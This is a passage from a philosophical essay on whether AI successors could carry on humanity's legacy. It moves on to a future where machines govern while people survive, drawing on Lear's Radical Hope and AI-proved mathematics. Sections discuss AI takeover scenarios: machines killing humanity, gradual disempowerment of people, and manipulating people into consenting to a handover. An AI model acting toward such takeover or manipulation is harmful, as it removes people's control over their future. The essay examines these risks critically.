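Sauchelli compares two accounts of what we are. One is animalism, the view that each of us is a biological organism. On this view, no machine without a living body could be one of us, however much of our culture it had learned. Many animalists could still accept that humanity might evolve into a new species, if they counted as one of us any organism with the right ancestry and enough of our characteristics.

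On psychological accounts, each of us is a mind whose survival depends on such things as memories, intentions and character. People who imagine surgeons moving their brain into another body often think they would go with it, which suggests they identify with their mind. On this view, a machine with the right kind of mind could be one of us, perhaps one of what Sauchelli calls our "exceptionally gifted brethren". But if such a mind can exist only in living tissue, ordinary computers are still excluded.

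Lavazza and Vilaça consider a possible way around this, which is to connect computers to brain organoids, tiny laboratory-grown models of the brain. Such a hybrid might qualify if minds like ours need neurons. An animalist would probably not accept it, since brain tissue in a dish is not a human organism.

Both accounts have awkward results. Suppose the environment deteriorates and people survive by gradually replacing everything except their brains with machinery. Sauchelli says an animalist would have to call this an extinction, though hardly anyone who went through it would agree. On some psychological accounts, an event that permanently cut everyone off from their memories could be an extinction even if no human organism died.

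A successor could be one of us without being anyone who is alive now. The insurance heirs would not have anyone's memories, so even on a psychological account they would be newcomers, as babies are. A parent would not object to this, because she wants a new person and not a copy of herself, but anyone who hoped to survive the disaster personally would have a serious objection.

Sauchelli doubts Finneron-Burns's suggestion that we may care whether human bodies in particular carry on. He thinks such kinship needs a strong justification if it is to guide important choices. People who are attached to humanity could answer, as they would about their families, that love needs no such justification. But that answer defends only their attachment to humanity. A mathematician who wants her proof understood has no obvious reason to care whether the reader is an organism, and readers of Homer don't have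 to be Greek. Parents are somewhere in between, because they may not care about biology for its own sake, but much of what they look forward to, such as first steps and family meals, involves a human body.

### How the successors take over

In 1882 a sixteen-year-old in New York State, Elmer Palmer, poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his property and was thinking of changing his will. The will was valid, and no statute barred murderers from inheriting. But in *Riggs v. Palmer* in 1889, the state's highest court ruled that Elmer could not inherit, because nobody should profit from their own crime. Many legal systems have a similar rule.

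The inheritance rule helps explain why the same machines might seem to be rightful heirs if they outlived us but not if they killed us. Machines that murdered humanity might keep the libraries open and finish the cathedrals, just as Elmer might have run the farm well, but they would still have no claim to be our successors in the sense that matters to people who want a story carried on. Lavazza and Vilaça's insurance heirs qualify because they outlive a disaster they did not cause. But Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that a superintelligence that ended humanity might be a reasonably satisfactory successor. Erler doubts this because such a machine would probably be an unconscious tool, like one that gives everybody cancer to find a cure quickly. The inheritance rule suggests that it would be a poor successor even if it were conscious.

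The comparison has limits, because when a court disqualifies a murderer, the property goes to somebody else, but after extinction there may be nobody else. A dying poet might rather have her killers read her poems than have nobody read them. English law also lets a murderer's children inherit in some cases, because they did nothing wrong. Machines built a thousand years after the killing might be similarly blameless.

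Handing over the world to machines would not be a crime if people consented to it, but it is difficult to say who could give that consent. A majority can't consent on behalf of a couple who want children. People could also be manipulated into consenting. Christiano fears that companies will be able to make AIs seem so sympathetic that anyone who questions whether they deserve sympathy looks like a monster. Courts set aside wills obtained by manipulation, and an agreement to hand over the world should meet at least that standard.

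Changing gradually helps only if people can see where they are going and can stop. Panickssery accepts gradual change as long as each generation endorses the next. But the uploads in Bostrom's story also change gradually, each freely choosing to buy one more module, and the result is a world with nobody in it, which none of them chose. Bostrom argues that if competition really pushed in this direction, only a single worldwide decision-making power could prevent it.

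How successors take over matters most for the story, because humanity stepping aside is a very different ending from humanity being murdered. It also matters to parents, because their children would be among those killed in a violent takeover. It matters less for some kinds of legacy, because successors that killed us could understand our theorems as well as peaceful ones could.

### Four imagined successors

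The last people might leave the world to any of these machines:

| Successor | Experience | Values | One of us | How it took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance heirs | Probably none at first | The human traits their makers chose | Not for animalists; doubtful on psychological accounts | Outlived a disaster they did not cause |
| Happy strangers | Rich and joyful | Care about one another, but not about anything human | Not for animalists; perhaps on psychological accounts | Everyone freely agreed to stop having children |
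| Usurpers | Rich | Love human art and science | Not for animalists; perhaps on psychological accounts | Killed everyone |
| Foster machines | Rich | Learned in human families, and partly their own | Not for animalists; probably on psychological accounts | Took over slowly, while people freely chose to have fewer children |

The insurance heirs would suit a physicist who wanted her field to continue, but they would do little for a father unless they created beings who could enjoy their lives. Even then, those beings might be nothing like his family. He might well vote to build the heirs anyway, because he has no better option.

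Someone who wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible should be delighted with the happy strangers, but most novelists should not be, because the strangers would have no use for their books. The paperclip-making machine in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* destroys all records of human history because it can use their atoms. The strangers might leave the records alone, but nobody would read them.

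The usurpers would read our books, and might read them very well. But they seem to have inherited our love of beauty without our belief that murder is wrong, so they lack one of our values rather than sharing it and failing to act on it. Yudkowsky worries about this kind of omission. A novelist who wrote about cruelty might wonder how much of the book they had understood.

The foster machines come closest to what people want. They grew up with human beings, argued with them and were sorry to see them go. Only an animalist would have to deny that such a machine was one of us, and even an animalist could love it. A couple who had raised one alongside their daughter might think of both as their children and still hope for their daughter to have a baby.

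## When people survive but machines lead

The couple's daughter might have her baby in the dependent future, where machines already run the world. Parents there still have children and novelists still have human readers, so this future seems to keep far more than the replacement future does. But hardly anyone in it could found a city, end a war or cure a disease.

People can lose control at one level and keep it at another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A woman in the dependent future might decide to learn the cello and raise two sons, and succeed at both, without having any say in how machines govern her country. The paper also summarizes Adam Bales's distinction between three ways AI could disempower people: by exercising power over them, by undermining their ability to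 get desirable things, or by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. The dependent future includes the third by definition. Whether it includes the other two depends on whether the machines and institutions in charge keep serving people.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions could stop serving people even if no machine ever rebelled. People influence governments and companies on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that governments and companies have always needed people to function. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. A company needs workers, whose wages pay for what companies sell.

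Machines could remove this need through decisions that each make sense on their own. A firm that waits for human managers to approve everything loses business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Once a government can tax AI companies and police the streets with machines, it has much less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. Paying everyone a generous basic income would not solve the problem, because people would depend on a government that hardly needed them.

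Norway's history suggests that this outcome is avoidable. It has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. The progress of 2026 makes that assumption look safer. But even if it holds, the outcome isn't guaranteed, since voters could refuse to hand over particular powers while their votes still count.

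Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but direct less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment can look like success. Suppose people direct 90 units of spending a year and machines direct 10. If human spending grows by 3 per cent a year and machine spending by 20 per cent, then after 30 years people will direct about 218 units and machines about 2,370, so the human share will have fallen from 90 per cent to about 8. People are richer, but machines could easily outbid them for the farmland they live on. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could eventually lead to extinction, so a comfortable dependent future might not last.

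### People who expect a handover

Some people building AI seem resigned to an outcome like this. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone at a big AI company who said that permanent human disempowerment was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everyone dying. Teslo discusses this attitude as "handoverism", the view that humanity should survive but entrust its direction to AI. On Teslo's reading, Scott Alexander favours a version in which people first become convinced that a godlike AI is fully aligned, then let it arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and where most of humanity would get to consent.

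We can't tell from three weeks of conversations in one city how common the attitude is, and Teslo admits that people who build a technology aren't especially good at predicting its effects on society. But others have noticed it too. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls it "the silent consensus" in a lecture published as Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*. Ball says many who share it dislike the outcome but can't think of a plausible alternative.

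Company leaders say they oppose a handover. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that nobody should be okay with one. In a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the argument against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI, because efficiency is no substitute for legitimacy. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei has said this consistently, but thinks the companies have no workable plan for avoiding a handover and that the only stable alternative is not to build superintelligence.

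Ball rejects the loss of human primacy partly because of the past. People came up out of the mud, asked why the stars were there, and invented law and song, so on this view their civilization belongs to them. Ball grants that machines that have read nearly the whole written record are also heirs in some sense, which weakens the argument, because an heir might have a claim to take over. Ball's better argument is that a citizen does not lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgement, so people shouldn't lose theirs because a machine does. The same would apply if Williams's wise visitors came to govern us. This argument gives people a strong claim to keep making decisions, but it leaves open how bad their lives would be if they stopped.

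### After the buffalo

Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) is about the Crow, a people of the western United States who survived the end of their way of life. They had hunted buffalo and fought other tribes for hunting territory. Near the end of the nineteenth century the buffalo disappeared, and the government pressed the Crow to settle on a reservation. Decades later their chief, Plenty Coups, told his life story to a white man and ended it with the loss of the buffalo. When the buffalo went away, he said, his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "After this nothing happened."

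Lear asks what would make the sentence literally true, though the speaker may only have been describing grief. As Taylor (2007) explains in *A Different Kind of Courage*, a Crow warrior won great honour by planting a stick in the ground during a battle and defending it to the death, which forced the enemy to recognize a Crow boundary. After the wars ended, a man could still push a stick into the earth, but this could no longer count as marking a boundary, or even as trying and failing to mark one. Lear compares two people who want a buffalo burger. One is in a restaurant that has just served the last buffalo. The warrior's position was like that of the other, who lives at a time when restaurants no longer exist, so nothing she says could count as ordering.

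The loss affected much more than fighting, because war had given meaning to many other things. Girls as well as boys took their names from famous exploits, and people prayed mainly for success in war. Lear writes that the Crow still prepared meals, but now only to survive. One woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand."

Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, thinks Lear wavers between two kinds of loss. A man whose wife dies can no longer be with her, but he still understands why he loved her. A man who falls out of love may find it incomprehensible that he ever felt that way. Dreyfus says the old way of life is impossible but still makes sense to both people in the burger example, since both could miss buffalo burgers. Lear answered in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) that he was concerned with practical intelligibility, which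 is easy to overlook if one treats the problem as theoretical. A warrior could remember exactly why planting the stick had been brave and still have no idea what would be brave now.

Some acts would become impossible in this way in the dependent future. Solon's rules were laws because Athenians were going to live under them. If machines drafted and adopted every law, a human assembly could still debate and vote, but it would not be legislating. The woman who led a strike won better pay because her employer needed the workers. People whose labour nobody needed couldn't strike, even if they stood outside a factory with placards.

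Human stories would change too. People would still fall in love, quarrel and make up, and tell stories about it. But machines would bring about most major events, and people would be minor characters in them. Someone who wants humanity's history to continue might be glad that people were still there to hear it, but sorry that little of it was about them.

### Differences from the Crow

The machines in the dependent future would not have to forbid anything or take anyone's land. The Crow faced a government that, like Canada's, repeatedly broke its agreements with Native peoples, and Lear counts unemployment and poverty among the causes of alcoholism on reservations, so it is hard to tell how much of the despair came from the loss of meaning. Rich people living under benevolent machines might suffer much less.

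They would probably also have more to fall back on. Taylor points out that if classical concerts disappeared, a virtuoso violinist could still be someone's husband, belong to a church, or earn a living another way. A Crow warrior had no alternative career. But Taylor's example is only partly reassuring, because it involves one profession disappearing while the rest of society carries on. Machines could take over the concerts and the other careers at the same time. People would then depend much more on family, friendship and worship to make life worthwhile.

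The Crow were better placed in one respect, though, because they were learning from other human beings. Plenty Coups had a dream about the chickadee, a bird that Crow tradition admired for listening to others and learning from their successes and failures. The dream foretold the end of the old life but promised that something good would come if the Crow learned to listen in the same way. Lear calls this "radical hope", meaning hope for a good that people don't yet have the concepts to understand. Plenty Coups told the young that the white man could oppress them with what he knew only until they learned it too. Crow delegations went to Washington and successfully lobbied to keep large territories. People may never be able to learn what a far more intelligent machine knows, however, in which case they could not use its knowledge to defend themselves.

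Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Reviewing *Radical Hope*, Chokr takes that objection seriously and asks whether the Crow survived only by no longer being Crow "in any recognizable and respectable way". The Crow Nation still exists, and the Crow are best placed to answer. Kulveit and colleagues observe that many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever, though marginal within modern states. They suggest that human culture could end up in a similar position. The comparison seems more encouraging than they intend, since it suggests that people can preserve what they value through a tradition even if they don't run the country.

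### Play, love and chosen difficulty

Nick Bostrom considers the most favourable version of such a future in his book *Deep Utopia* (2024). He supposes that machines can do practically everything better than people can, and that everyone is safe and rich. He thinks life could still be very good. People could enjoy themselves, have beautiful and interesting experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves purposes by choosing goals that only their own effort can achieve, such as running a marathon. Other purposes could come from traditions or from other people's wishes. For example, a grandmother might want her grandchild to sing at her birthday, even if others sing better.

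Chess gives some reason to hope that people will still value activities that machines do better. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and millions of people still play. But Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, saying that nobody could defeat AI. He had wanted to be the best, which most players never expect to be.

Scheffler's remark about Monopoly helps show what games can replace. Players would care about a hotel on a square as much in a world run by machines as in an infertile one, because the hotel never mattered outside the game. For the same reason, Monopoly is a poor substitute for work done for its results. Scheffler's asteroid would discourage cancer researchers by making a cure nearly useless. Machines might find a cure and keep patients healthy for centuries, but they would make the researchers unnecessary.

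A researcher who only wanted patients to recover should be delighted by this. If she wanted to help cure them, she won't be satisfied by a game in which a machine hides the answer and lets her look for it. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a utopia in which people built houses and did science only as games, and he worried that they might think their lives worthless once they realized this. He may have been too pessimistic, since children and retired people often live happily without doing anything the world depends on, although many retired people did useful work earlier and children can expect to do it later.

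Love is less vulnerable to machines than work is. A mother in hospital would want her son to visit rather than a machine, even if the machine were a better nurse. But people usually show love partly by being useful. Teslo finds no satisfying account of how they would remain useful to one another, and Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to be more patient and understanding than most friends. The mother might still want her son's company but take all her troubles to a machine.

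### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have already faced some of these problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's AI, Claude. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes a four-page announcement and a formal proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified the proof the next day. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

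A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read the proof, and might still understand very little of it. Five days after the announcement there was a 76,000-line version, which would take less than three days to read at the same speed but far longer to understand.

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, issued a declaration, posted by Tao (2026) as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, about the race to solve famous problems. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, which takes time and depends on human interaction (quoted in The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). A student who works on a problem for three years and fails may learn a great deal that she would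 not learn by hearing the answer in the news.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. He argues that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that people can interpret a machine's proof together. They already have to work together to understand the classification of finite simple groups, whose human-written proof runs to thousands of pages, too much for any one person to absorb fully. András Juhász writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that we should preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not leave problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working.

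If understanding is the real goal, mathematics could do fairly well in the dependent future. People can understand a theorem that a machine proved, just as they can one that Euclid proved. But some mathematicians' reactions suggest that discovery also mattered to them for its own sake. One night in October, OpenAI released hundreds of results in more than 700 papers. According to Revue21's *Maths et IA*, Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the medallists who had signed the declaration, wept and said that the company had annihilated his field of research. The papers did not stop him from understanding mathematics, and might even have helped him understand it. But if machines always answer open questions first, people will no longer be able to settle one, much as the Crow could no longer mark a boundary with a stick.

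### What a mathematician could leave behind

It is already getting harder for mathematicians to leave their names on theorems. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* recounts how Stadlmann, a young mathematician, published a result on the gaps between primes, and several AI companies announced stronger results within days. Tao was relieved that Stadlmann had published first.

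People also disagree about whose name belongs on a proof. The technical paper on the Erdős unit distance problem lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck thought it would be wrong to single out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof, because the whole company had contributed. Most publishers won't accept an AI tool as an author because they say it can't take responsibility for the paper. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves authorship for humans. According to Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, some mathematicians refused to sign because they think an AI that produces a valid proof can sometimes deserve authorship. Silicon Reckoner defends the declaration's position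 as a political stance rather than something that follows from the concept of an author. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

A mathematician can also leave a good question. Bernhard Riemann died in 1866 without proving his hypothesis. If he wanted to prove it himself, nobody else could have fulfilled that wish, but if he wanted someone to settle it, the wish came true 160 years later. The result still carries his name because he saw that the question was worth asking. Future mathematicians could also leave questions, definitions and new ways of looking at a subject, although machines may become better at these too.

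Teaching is probably the safest legacy. Suppose a mathematician explains the new proof so clearly that her students see why the hypothesis had to be true. If the medallists are right, she has achieved the real goal of mathematics, even though she discovered nothing. A machine might explain it better, but her students would still have learned it from her, and some may explain it her way to their own students. This is much less than Duminil-Copin could once have hoped for, but it is not so different from what most mathematicians had before, since few people outside their classrooms ever knew their names.

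### Children with less to take over

Parents would keep most of what they want. They could still love and raise a child, see a grandfather's temper in her, and die expecting her to outlive them. But they would have less to pass on. Taylor asks what it meant for a Crow man to be a father when he could no longer teach his children to be warriors. Similarly, if the world no longer needed human surgeons, a surgeon could teach her son to operate only as a hobby.

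Most parents in history also had no power to hand on. A medieval peasant had no influence over the king and did not expect his daughter to have any. But if machines led, nobody's child could have such influence, which would be new. Today, almost no girl whose parents tell her she might cure a disease or become prime minister will do either, but some girls will. Losing that possibility may not much trouble parents who care only about their own child's happiness. It should trouble them more if they also hope she will help decide what happens next.

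Someone could reasonably decide not to have children because of this, though it seems too strong to say that a comfortable and loved child would be wronged by being born into such a world. It is too early to say how many people are already making this decision for that reason. The host of the Silicon Valley dinner, who expected uploading to replace having children, is hardly typical of the public. Ball mentions a baby son as a reason to resist the loss of human primacy, and expresses no regret about having him.

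Birth rates in most rich countries were falling long before people used chatbots, so a further fall would be weak evidence of AI's effect. To study that effect well, researchers would ask a large sample of people what they expect from AI and follow them for years to see who had children, while accounting for income, housing and general pessimism. They would also have to ask what people feared, because a woman who thinks AI will kill her children has a different reason for not having them from one who thinks they would be comfortable but unneeded.
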